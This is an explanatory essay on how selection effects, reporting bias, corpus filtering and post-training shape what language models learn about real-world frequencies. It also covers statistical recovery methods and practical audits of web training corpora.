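# Selection effects and reporting bias in what text predictors learn about the world

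## How a text predictor's picture of the world gets selected

A text predictor is a computer model that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text before it. The large language models behind today's chat assistants all start out as text predictors. Their developers train them on a collection of documents called a training corpus, and the models learn its patterns. These corpora now run to trillions of words, much of it from the web.

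People use these models to learn about the world, such as how common an illness is, what a country's voters think of a tax, or what will happen next year. This works to the extent that the text represents the world accurately. But a corpus contains only text that people chose to write, that survived, and that the corpus builders kept, and each of these filters can make something more or less common in the corpus than it is in the world. A selection effect is a difference between a record and the world caused by what gets into the record.

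### What training rewards

Before training, software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program looks up the token that did come next, computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the penalty would have been a little smaller. Over trillions of tokens this drives down the average penalty, known as the cross-entropy loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it as

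L(p̂) = E<sub>x∼p</sub>[−log p̂(x)],

where p is the distribution of the training text and p̂ is the model's. The average runs over texts. Nothing in the formula refers to the events that the texts describe.

Suppose a corpus holds a thousand passages that open with a family coming home in the evening. In 300 of them the family sits down to supper, and in the other 700 something more eventful happens, such as a quarrel, a burglary or a call from the hospital. A model that gives supper the probability q incurs an average penalty of −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.3, the share of supper passages in the corpus. Now suppose that real families eat supper on nine in ten such evenings. A model that gave supper a probability of 0.9 would be right about families, but its average penalty would be 1.64 instead of 0.61, so training would push its estimate down towards 0.3.

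Real corpora seldom repeat a passage a thousand times, so a model has to pool similar contexts, and its probabilities might then no longer match the frequencies in the training text. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that a version of the match should survive. They take all the texts to which the model gives more than some set probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and rescale all probabilities to sum to one. The gap between the model's original total for that group and the group's actual share of the training text equals the slope of the loss at s = 1. If there is a gap, some small rescaling would lower the loss, so training could still improve the model.

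Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the idea from strings to meanings. If a model gives its top answer a 70% probability on each of a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, lowering that probability would reduce the loss. They assume that training captures such "easy wins", which is a modest assumption because it does not require the model to be the best possible. They tested the consequences of this assumption in more than 650 experiments on models of very different sizes. Models trained only on text prediction were nearly always well calibrated (their probabilities matched how often they were right) when they answered without first writing out their reasoning.

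The questions were trivia and mathematics, where the written answer is mostly the true one, so good calibration there gives little assurance about subjects where what people write differs from what is true. The argument is also clearest for short answers. As *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains, errors accumulate as a model generates text, so the frequency of suppers in a thousand long sampled stories may not even match their frequency in the corpus.

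### The journey of one supper

A family's lentil soup on a Tuesday can affect a model only if somebody writes about it, and usually nobody does. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen or hold and how often people write about them. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers try to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, so they leave out what everyone assumes. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces reporting bias to this habit. It also found that in text corpora, objects with one typical colour appear with a colour word less often than objects that come in several. News shows the same bias on a larger scale. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats an example from Gordon and Van Durme, who described the problem in 2013, that motorcycles may crash more often than planes but plane crashes get far more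 mentions.

If a member of the family does write about the soup, the text may go into a paper diary or a private group chat. To reach a training corpus, it has to be digital and public, which depends on who the family is. Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies are over-represented both in research and in online text; whether a model's answers lean the same way is a separate empirical question. Writers rarely have any say in what happens to their text next. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that many people whose web pages feed these corpora never consented and do not know their pages are used.

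Then a crawler, a program that copies web pages, has to fetch the post. Most developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model in unusual detail, counts how many documents remained after each stage of processing. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. They dropped pages from blocklisted sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, and everything that a classifier did not label as English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates brought the number to 9.7 billion, and 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final training mix. The total drop of about 99% overstates how much of people's writing was lost, because the archive captures the same page again and again. Of the documents that survived the first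 filters, two thirds were exact copies of others. The fall from 9.7 to 3.15 billion better measures how many distinct pages the developers could have used but did not.

Our soup post is especially likely to be discarded because it is short. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a filtering pipeline for web text, reports that the pipeline discarded 9.0 million documents from a 2025 sample of Common Crawl for having too few words. These documents averaged around fifty tokens each and together held only 0.11% of the sample's tokens. A developer who watches token counts would hardly notice the loss, but people's remarks about an ordinary evening tend to be about that long. Language identification removed far more, 81% of all tokens, and would have removed the post if the family had written it in the wrong language.

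A post that passes the filters may still get little weight in training. The Olmo developers scored pages with a quality classifier that was trained with instruction data, plain-language explanations and chat logs as positive examples and ordinary web pages as negative ones. An explanation of why lentils need no soaking would presumably score higher than a note that the soup was nice. The developers then repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times, and gave extra weight to science and software because small trial models trained on such mixes did better on benchmarks. Ziems and colleagues cite the definition of "quality" as one way developers' own values enter a model.

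More recent training mixes can be even further from everyday life. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a mix, by tokens, of 35% English web text, 5% web text in all other languages, 35% code, and 24% science, technology and mathematics. The English web pages came to 47.0 trillion tokens after deduplication. Rule-based filters cut that to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion. On average, training made 2.3 passes through the code but only about 0.7 of a pass through the non-English web text.

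A process that threw away 99% of all events at random would leave a small corpus with the right proportions. Distortion arises when stages keep suppers and burglaries at different rates, though some stages partly correct the distortion from others. Deduplication, for example, collapses a burglary story that a hundred sites copied from one news agency into a single document, which brings the corpus somewhat closer to the actual rate of burglaries. Filtering may add distortion. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that filters for toxic language may remove dialect disproportionately and that English-centred filters may shift the balance of topics. Statisticians can represent all these stages with a single selection variable, equal to 1 for a case that reaches the corpus and 0 for one that does not.

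### What happens after the corpus

Most people never use the model that comes out of this process directly. A base model is a predictor that has learned only from its corpus, before any training to behave as an assistant. A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further on instructions, ratings or rewards, and nearly every chat product runs on one. (The line is blurring. Olmo 3's base model goes through a middle stage of 100 billion tokens that includes machine-written mathematics and questions and about 6% instruction data, so even its base model does not reflect purely human writing.)

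Post-training changes the probabilities. Kalai and colleagues note that it may replace cross-entropy with reinforcement learning, in which case the argument for matching frequencies no longer applies. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a small model, Mistral-7B. The base version and a version further trained to imitate example answers were reasonably calibrated. The third version, which was also trained on comparisons of better and worse answers, was markedly worse calibrated.

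The most direct evidence on where a distortion comes from is a study that tested one model at successive stages of training. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave 4,442 requests, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", to four successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They made each request thirty times per version and counted it as biased when one answer made up more than 65% of the samples. The share of biased requests was 17.8% in the base model, 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after training on preferences, and 51.5% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Based on these figures, an auditor who tested only the last version and attributed its biases to web text would often be blaming the wrong stage.

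The corpus still appears to be the source of some favourites, though. Vo and colleagues also embedded each request in thirty everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Favourites that survived this rewording accounted for 9.8% of requests in the base model and 12.6% in the final model, so most of the growth was in favourites tied to a particular phrasing. The persistent favourites were also much more likely to match the base model's first choice. The requests came from the model's own instruction data, which may make instruction tuning look more influential than it would elsewhere, and a preference for monarch butterflies is not a belief about how many there are. Even so, attributing a distortion to the corpus requires running the same test on the base model.

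### Someone who depends on the conditionals

Anyone who prompts a text predictor for evidence relies on the probability it gives to a continuation, given the prompt. If it writes a thousand stories about an evening at home, the share that include supper estimates how often such stories include it, not how often real evenings do. If it is asked for a retired farmer's opinions, its answer draws on text by farmers who write and by journalists and novelists who write about farmers.

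Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, propose a far more ambitious use. They want to get valuable work, such as research on AI safety, by giving a powerful predictor a prompt that implies capable people have produced that work, and letting it predict what they wrote. They explain the selection problem by comparing the process that turns the world into internet data and then, through scraping and filtering, into tokens to a camera. The model learns to predict what the camera shows, so a user can condition only on observations. For example, a prompt can specify that a document claims to contain a correct proof, but not that the proof is correct.

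Their own trial shows the difference. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", a GPT-3.5 model continued by saying that no single solution exists. That is a good prediction, because documents with such titles rarely contain a full solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is a research organisation) in front of the same title, the model produced text announcing a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or merely what such a report would sound like. They acknowledge that these were single samples from a post-trained model, but the difficulty of telling the two apart does not depend on the samples.

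Forecasting poses a further problem because no training corpus contains documents from the future. A user who wants a forecast and writes a prompt dated 2050 may instead get a page that someone today might write and date 2050. Hubinger and colleagues thought this was the likelier behaviour in the models they had. One GPT-3.5 model often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they carried dates after 2022, but classified the same articles as authentic when they carried earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, since the model could classify an article as authentic again when its date was changed to 2100, and they held their conclusion weakly.

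### A skewed corpus and a skewed model

A model can be right about the world even where its corpus is lopsided, because text carries a lot of indirect evidence about things people seldom report. For example, recipes are often written for four people, parents post rules about phones at the table, and government surveys record how households spend their evenings. A model that combines such clues could estimate fairly accurately how often families eat supper together, even if it has seen few descriptions of those meals.

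The experiments on colour suggest that something like this does happen, within limits. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that small models amplify reporting bias, but Liu and colleagues concluded that very large ones overcome some of the bias that arises from which words appear near each other. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes more cautiously from earlier work that models escape the bias only to some extent. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), a study of how models put their own internal representations into words, related colour errors in newer models to gaps in training frequency. A larger gap made an error much more likely on average, but the gap was a poor predictor of individual errors. When a case with the error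 was compared with a case without it, the gap was larger in the case with the error only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Training rewards a model for continuing each kind of text the way that kind usually continues. A model could therefore give a sound figure when asked how often families eat together, yet fill its stories with burglaries because burglaries are common in stories. Both outputs would be good predictions of text, but only the first would be usable as an estimate of frequency. Counting family meals in the corpus therefore cannot establish what a given model will answer, and a wrong answer does not by itself show that the corpus is skewed. Both the corpus and the model need testing, the model with the prompts its user plans to rely on.

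## Describing the selection process before trusting a probability

Before testing a corpus or a model, a user has to write down both the probability they want and the one that training pushes the model towards. Suppose Y is the outcome, such as whether a family ate supper together on a given evening, and X is what the prompt states, such as that the family lives in a village. The user wants P(Y | X), the share of all village evenings on which the family ate together. But even a model that fitted its corpus perfectly would learn P(Y | X, S = 1), the same share among only the evenings that reached the corpus, which the selection variable S marks with a 1.

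### Odds in text and odds in the world

Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities. For an outcome y and a prompt x,

P(y | x, S = 1) = P(S = 1 | y, x) × P(y | x) / P(S = 1 | x).

Write the same line for a rival outcome y′ and divide one by the other. The term P(S = 1 | x) appears in both and cancels, which leaves

P(y | x, S = 1) / P(y′ | x, S = 1) = [P(y | x) / P(y′ | x)] × [P(S = 1 | y, x) / P(S = 1 | y′, x)].

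The odds in the record are the odds in the world multiplied by how much more likely one outcome is than the other to get recorded. Text needs a small adjustment, because people may mention one event thousands of times. The report rate, the average number of mentions in a corpus per real occurrence, takes the place of the chance of being recorded:

odds in text = odds in the world × ratio of report rates.

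Only the ratio matters, however low the two rates are.

Crashes show how large the ratio can get. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) compares official US crash counts for 2006 with how often phrases such as "plane crash" and "motorcycle accident" appeared in about a trillion words of web text from around that year. The last column divides mentions by crashes.

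| Vehicle | Crashes | Share of crashes | Mentions | Share of mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 97.7% | 1,748,832 | 66.7% | 0.40 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 2.3% | 269,158 | 10.3% | 2.65 |
| Plane | 83 | 0.002% | 603,933 | 23.0% | 7,276 |

There was one actual plane crash for every 1,223 motorcycle crashes, but the report rate for planes was about 2,743 times the rate for motorcycles. Dividing 2,743 by 1,223 gives the ratio in the text, about 2.2 plane crashes for each motorcycle crash. A predictor that matched these phrase counts would assign planes a 23% share of crashes, when the real share was about one in 54,000.

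These report rates are only illustrative. The web text includes old disasters, foreign ones and presumably films, not just crashes in the United States in 2006. The search patterns probably undercount cars, since a driver who writes "I had an accident" need not mention the car. The plane crash count depends on the definition used, which here is any event that damaged the plane. But even if the true number of plane crashes behind those mentions were a hundred times higher, the report rate for planes would still be 27 times that for motorcycles.

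A user also has to decide which frequency they need. Someone choosing how to travel needs crashes per mile, and by the same official figures there was one crash per 122,209 miles by motorcycle, per 387,562 miles by car and per 80 million miles by plane. Even perfectly correcting the crash mentions would not produce these rates, because hardly anyone writes about the miles traveled without a crash.

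### When selected data are enough

A user who knew the report rates would usually know the real frequencies too. More often, users know only roughly why some cases are recorded and others are not. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, explain how to represent this knowledge in a selection diagram. The analyst draws a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, then adds a node S for whether a case enters the data, with an arrow to S from every variable that affects this.

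Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved when such a diagram is enough. They call P(Y | X) recoverable if any two worlds that fit the diagram and produce the same selected data must agree on P(Y | X). Without outside data, P(Y | X) is recoverable if and only if Y is independent of S given X, which means that among cases with the same X, recorded and unrecorded ones have the same mix of outcomes.

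Suppose a corpus contains daily bulletins from weather stations, with many more from cities than from small towns, and each station publishes on a fixed schedule whatever the weather. Let Y be rain and X the place. Place affects which days reach the corpus, but within any one place the recorded days are no wetter than the others. P(rain | place) can therefore be recovered as the share of that place's bulletins that report rain. The share across all bulletins would still be wrong for the country as a whole, because cities are overrepresented.

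If the bulletins are replaced with diaries, whose writers mention the weather more often when it is bad, the diagram gains an arrow from rain to S, and P(rain | place) is no longer recoverable. A numerical example in the spirit of the proof shows why. In one town it rains on half of all days, and diarists mention the weather on 60% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. In another town it rains on 75% of days, and diarists mention the weather on 40% of days whether wet or dry. Per hundred days, each town produces 30 entries about rain and 10 about dry weather. Since the two sets of diaries match, no analysis of them could reveal which town is wetter. In a supplement to the paper, Bareinboim and colleagues add that when a diagram fails the test in this way, the selected and true probabilities agree only by coincidence.

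Economists encountered this problem long ago in studies of women's pay. A survey can record a market wage only for a woman who has a job, and unobserved factors may affect both the wage she could earn and her decision to work. Hünermund and Bareinboim note that correcting for this from the selected data requires stronger assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationships between the variables.

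Selective reporting can distort the odds of an event without distorting how those odds compare across conditions. If diarists mention wet days at three times the rate of dry ones, the odds of rain in their diaries will be three times too high in every season, but the ratio of winter odds to summer odds will still be right. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that this odds ratio is recoverable when selection depends only on the outcome, here rain. The ratio becomes unreliable if diarists are more likely to mention rain in summer than in winter. Selection that depends on both season and rain can even create a correlation that does not exist in the world.

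All of this depends on having the right diagram, and selected data rarely reveal that a diagram is wrong. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that they require a lot of knowledge from the analyst, but argue that any correction method relies on the same knowledge, whether or not its user states it. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than including it. If a diagram doesn't allow the selection bias to be corrected, adding arrows never changes that. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) extends this point to experiments. So if a user can think of one plausible way for the outcome to affect what gets written, and X does not block it, they can stop working on the diagram and look for outside data.

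### What outside data add

Suppose that some further variable C accounts for the selection, so that among cases with the same X and the same C, recording no longer depends on the outcome. Suppose also that a census or some other unselected source gives the distribution of C. Bareinboim and colleagues show that P(Y | X) is then recoverable as

P(y | x) = Σ<sub>c</sub> P(y | x, c, S = 1) × P(c | x).

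The selected data supply the probability of the outcome within each group, and the outside source supplies the size of each group.

He et al. use the example of a drug trial that enrols 70% of severely ill patients but only 30% of mildly ill ones, in a population with equal numbers of each. If 40% of severe cases and 80% of mild cases recover on the drug, the trial's recovery rate is 52%, because severe cases make up 70% of the trial. Weighting the two groups equally, as in the population, gives the correct 60%. The same arithmetic would apply to a patients' forum where the severely ill post more, as long as severity is the only reason that posters' outcomes differ from other patients'.

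That last condition is usually the weak point. Hafer and Marx (2025), in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, discuss a bank that wants to know how income relates to loan default but sees defaults only on the loans it issued. If it has income and spending records for a wider, unselected group, and these account for its lending decisions, it can fit a model of default to the issued loans and average the model's predictions over the wider group. But if loan officers also relied on impressions from the interview, and those impressions helped predict default, some bias would remain.

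Outside data on the outcome itself can help too. Suppose journalists over-report plane crashes relative to car and motorcycle crashes, but weather doesn't affect which crashes of each type they cover. The text then accurately reflects how often each type of crash happens in fog. A user could combine those rates with official counts of each type to estimate what share of crashes in fog involve planes, which the text alone would greatly overstate.

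### What a prompt can and cannot fix

A diagram for text should include the factors that affect whether somebody writes about a case, whether the text survives, and whether corpus builders keep it, though it can omit some of them. For example, it can leave out a filter that drops pages with too many symbols if those pages describe the same mix of outcomes as the rest. A diagram for studying ordinary evenings should probably include the minimum-length rule for web pages, because remarks about such evenings tend to be short.

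If a variable in the diagram accounts for the selection, a user can try naming it in the prompt. With the weather bulletins, asking about rain in a particular town replaces a probability that fails the test with one that passes. To get a national figure, the user then has to average the answers, weighting each by its town's real share of the country.

Naming a variable in a prompt may not fix its value. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between writing "New York Times" in a prompt and conditioning on an article having appeared on the newspaper's website. Even a web address stored with the training text could be fake or mislabelled. Details in a prompt can also introduce a new selection effect. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, imagine a tired user who gives a model her age (45), sex, body mass index (29) and non-smoking status and asks for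 the baseline probability that she has diabetes. Although these details should narrow the estimate, documents that list all of them about one person are likely to be case reports and exam questions, where illness is much more common than in the general population.

Plečko and colleagues measured how far models' probabilities were from the real ones, using ten sources of US data such as the census and national health surveys. Some prompts asked about a person, for example whether someone aged 16 had ever used marijuana. The researchers then compared the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" with the survey's. On their scale, 0 means no better than an uninformed guess and 100 means statistically indistinguishable from the survey. The best models averaged 22 when prompts gave one characteristic and 17 with two to five. When prompts asked for the probability itself, the best averages rose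 to 41 and 33.

The direct questions probably drew more on published statistics. If so, the user has to describe a different selection process, the one that determines which statistics get published and repeated. But neither style of prompt did well. On the tasks that the researchers also gave to two OpenAI models, answering every question with the population average would have scored 46, and no model did noticeably better. Those models are now more than a year old, and the scores reflect selection as well as every other source of error.

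Sometimes rewording the prompt can't help. If the outcome itself drives the reporting, as with the diarists, the prompt can hold the selecting variable fixed only by stating the outcome, which assumes the answer. If the selecting variable never appears in text, the model can't have learned to use a description of it. If some cases never reach the corpus, their report rate in the odds formula is zero, and no correction factor can recover their frequency from zero mentions. The user then depends on someone else having counted those cases and published the result.

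### Why more text from the same process does not help

If a developer doubles a corpus by collecting more of the same kind of text, both report rates double. Their ratio stays the same, so the odds in the text do not change, and the larger corpus only gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong odds.

A pair of surveys from the pandemic shows how costly this can be. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, examined a survey of Facebook users that collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of US adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, compared with official counts. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. They break the error of a survey average into three factors:

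error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between responding and the answer given, N is the size of the population, n is the number of responses, and σ is the standard deviation of the answer across the population. With roughly 255 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of only about 0.01 is enough to produce a 17-point error. In April the Facebook survey's estimate was worth no more than a simple random sample of ten people. Raising n shrinks the square root, which looks like progress. But if the extra responses come from the same kinds of people in the same proportions, ρ rises by just enough to cancel the gain.

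Designers of one of the surveys replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number captures a survey's worth, and that a big survey may still be good for tracking trends. It can track trends if its bias holds steady, for the same reason that the diarists' odds ratio survives. Here the bias grew, from errors of only a few points in January. But the Facebook survey's ranking of the states improved, from a correlation of 0.31 with the official ranking in March to 0.78 in May, so some comparisons became usable even as estimates of the overall level got worse.

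Models trained on captioned images show a similar pattern. People seldom mention in captions where objects are relative to each other or what is absent from the picture. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1% of captions in a web collection of two billion describe a spatial relation visible in the image. In the 32 models they tested, trained on 80 million to two billion captioned images, more data and larger models did not improve answers about spatial relations or the order of events, and improved counting only slowly. Adding translated captions from other languages made a model worse at three of the four skills tested.

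Changing the instructions to caption writers had a much larger effect on the captions. When researchers asked for a meaningful negation, 52% of captions contained one, compared with 2% for the same 100 photographs under a standard instruction. The benefit to models is less certain. Extra training on data rich in counting raised one model's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%. Several commercial models scored above 90% on some of these tests, but their developers have not disclosed the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether scale or different data explains the high scores.

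### Questions to answer before using a conditional as evidence

- What is the outcome, in which population and period, and is the wanted figure per event, per person or per mile?
- What makes people more likely to write about a case, and archives and corpus builders more likely to keep the text? Does the outcome itself do so?
- Among cases that match the prompt, would the recorded ones have the same mix of outcomes as the unrecorded ones?
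- If not, which further variable would make them comparable, and does an unselected source give its distribution?
- Does the prompt draw on descriptions of individual cases or on published statistics, and what selected those?
- Which cases never reach text at all?
- Would a comparison do instead of a level, and is the ratio of report rates the same on both sides of it?
- How large would the ratio of report rates have to be to overturn the conclusion? Odds of two to one in text reverse if people report the likelier-looking outcome more than twice as often, while odds of a thousand to one can survive a good deal of uneven reporting.

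## Auditing what a training corpus contains

A selection diagram shows which factors could have kept cases out of a corpus. To learn what got in, someone has to audit the corpus itself, in five steps:

1. Choose what to count: documents, tokens, websites or authors.
2. Draw a random sample in which every unit has a known chance of selection.
3. Label the language, place, topic and source of each sampled unit.
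4. Estimate how often the labels are wrong, and correct the totals.
5. Compare the totals with an outside benchmark, such as populations or numbers of speakers.

In 2021 Dodge and colleagues published an influential audit of C4, a cleaned English corpus made from Common Crawl. It covered where the pages came from, what they contained and what the filters had removed. A later project, *What's In My Big Data?*, built tools for counting and searching across several open corpora. Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, carries an index of Common Crawl's April 2026 crawl with one row for each of its 2.19 billion pages. Anyone can now tabulate the languages or domains within minutes for a few cents, but choosing the right unit and trusting the labels are still hard.

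### What to count

Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, audited the Slovak part of FineWeb2, an open corpus that covers more than a thousand languages. They found a content farm, a network of sites filled with machine-generated text. It accounts for 0.8% of the hosts (named sites, such as news.example.com) in the Slovak corpus, 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. Models are trained token by token, so the share of words is the best guide to how much the farm could affect a model. Counting hosts is a better way to judge how many separate publishers the corpus includes, though one operator can run thousands of hosts.

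Corpora differ in what they count as a document. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) gives the sizes of several corpora. BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, has about 74 million documents averaging 17 tokens, so each one must be roughly a sentence. Documents in C4 average more than 400 tokens. If an auditor pooled the two, the novels would make up 17% of the documents but less than 1% of the tokens.

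Published figures for the share of English on the web vary widely for similar reasons. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied Common Crawl pages with a reasonable amount of text. In August 2026, 35.9% of them were entirely in English, and 61% had at least some English, in some cases perhaps only in a menu or footer. Common Crawl itself classifies each page by the first language detected, which gives about 41%. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* counts sites instead of pages and reports 49.5%. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* covers the whole web and puts English at about 20% of pages and Chinese at 19%. It also estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each, so a count that gives each site one language would miss many of the languages on those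 sites.

### Languages and places

Common Crawl computes its language shares by running a detector called CLD2 on HTML pages only. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the shares from a March 2026 crawl beside each language's number of speakers, including second-language speakers. The last column below gives the ratio of the two.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Share per 100 million speakers |
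|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06% | 2.7% |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 4.4% |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72% | 4.6% |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99% | 0.45% |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66% | 0.83% |
| French | 310 | 4.61% | 1.5% |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04% | 5.1% |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 11.5% |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% | 0.55% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 0.18% |
| Nepali | 32 | 0.053% | 0.17% |

Russian is not in the table, but *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it accounts for 6.5% of pages and 3.1% of the world's speakers. Czech has about 65 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. English has fewer pages per speaker than several smaller languages because so many of its speakers learned it as a second language, and they may do most of their writing in another language. Counting only native speakers would make the English figure several times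 higher.

The number of speakers of a language is also a poor benchmark for some questions about people. Burkert and colleagues point out that Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but that the Philippine internet is mostly in English. A corpus could therefore contain plenty of text by Filipinos and very little Tagalog.

Errors in language labels matter little for English but can matter a lot for Somali. *Infini-News* (2026) ran two detectors over 1.36 billion news articles, and their counts of English articles differed by less than 3%. *SomaliWeb v1* (Dahir, 2026) compared three detectors on 200 texts, 40 of them in Somali. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of Somali texts found with the share of "Somali" labels that were right, were 0.14, 0.83 and 0.88 out of 1. The sample is small, but an auditor using the worst of these detectors would badly misjudge how much Somali a corpus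 holds. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) provides web text in 109 languages for measuring such errors.

A page's place of origin is harder to label than its language. Common Crawl maps country domains such as .de and .ke to continents. In its 2026 crawls, European domains held 29.7% of pages, Asian ones 8.9%, South American ones 3.0%, North American ones 1.6% and African ones 0.6%. The North American share is low because most American sites use .com and other endings that belong to no country. Such endings account for more than half of all pages, so the continental shares could be far off, but that probably doesn't explain Africa's low figure. Nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa, and about a third of the unplaced pages would have to be African for its share of pages to match its share of people.

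The same statistics show how much a corpus can depend on the way the crawler worked in a given year. European domains rose from 4.7% of pages in 2015 to 21.5% in 2017. Domains ending in .uk fell from 2.4% in 2021 to 0.8% in 2023, then returned to 2.1% in 2024, and Brazilian and Australian domains dipped and recovered at the same time. It is very unlikely that people in all three countries wrote less and then resumed at the same time, so the cause was presumably the crawl. A corpus built from 2023 crawls would have underrepresented all three countries.

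Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to assign a country or territory to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb, based on its web address. They could do so for only 25.6% of them. In the samples they checked, 22% of their most confident labels matched the server's location and 41% matched the region declared in the page's code. A mismatch is not necessarily an error, since a site written for Egyptians may run on a French server, but none of these signals shows where the author lives.

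Their topic labels need similar caution. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of 5,954 combinations of language and region, grouped them into topics by similarity, and sorted the topics into 14 cultural categories. Their method sends doubtful cases to a language model for review, and 99.97% of topics counted as doubtful. The categories are also broad. In the US sample, "Restaurant Dining" falls under "Concepts" and "US Politics" under "Demographics". Measuring how much of the corpus is about food would require different categories. It would also require weighting each region by its size, because a small region can contribute as many sampled documents as a large one.

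Labelling pages by source can show differences that page counts for each language miss. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified pages from state media in FineWeb2. They made up 1.0% of the Russian pages and 0.2% of the Chinese ones, but 17.8% of the Uyghur, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. A model trained on this corpus could therefore draw on a very different mix of sources when answering the same question about a government in Uyghur than in Russian.

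### A worked example: text written by AI

Visokay and colleagues set out to estimate how much of the web now contains AI-written text. Such text is a poor substitute for human reports for anyone using a predictor as evidence about the world, because it may reflect what an earlier model assigned high probability rather than what a person observed.

They defined the population as pages that Common Crawl captured successfully and that had at least 500 characters of main text. These pages made up 58% of captures. They sampled from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. Because a simple random sample of pages would have included few from the best-connected sites, they sorted domains into six strata by PageRank. This score is high for sites that many other high-scoring sites link to. They took every domain in the top stratum, about 900 per crawl, and a random sample of domains from each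 of the others, then drew random pages from each selected domain. This gave them 5.1 million pages, each with a known chance of selection.

They ran a detector from the company Pangram on every page and a second one, Binoculars, on pages with English. They had set the Pangram detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written text in benchmarks. On web pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing AI text, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The false alarms clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates caused them. An auditor who assumed the 1% error rate applied to these pages would have wrongly concluded that AI wrote more than a quarter of the bilingual ones.

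If p is the true share of AI pages, the detector's sensitivity is the share of those pages that it catches, and

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate.

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Suppose the detector flags 25% of English-only pages. If its false-positive rate is 4.5% and its sensitivity is the 72% it scored on one English benchmark, the corrected share is 0.205 / 0.675, or about 30%. Visokay and colleagues fitted a larger statistical model that makes this kind of correction for each type of page and includes uncertainty about the error rates in its estimates. They then weighted the estimate for each type by that type's share of the whole crawl, a method called poststratification.

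Researchers estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% in the most central stratum and 27.5% in the least central, which includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. It was 32.8% for English-only pages, 20.2% for bilingual pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% for .com domains, compared with 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. Most of these gaps remained when the researchers compared groups with the same mix of other page characteristics.

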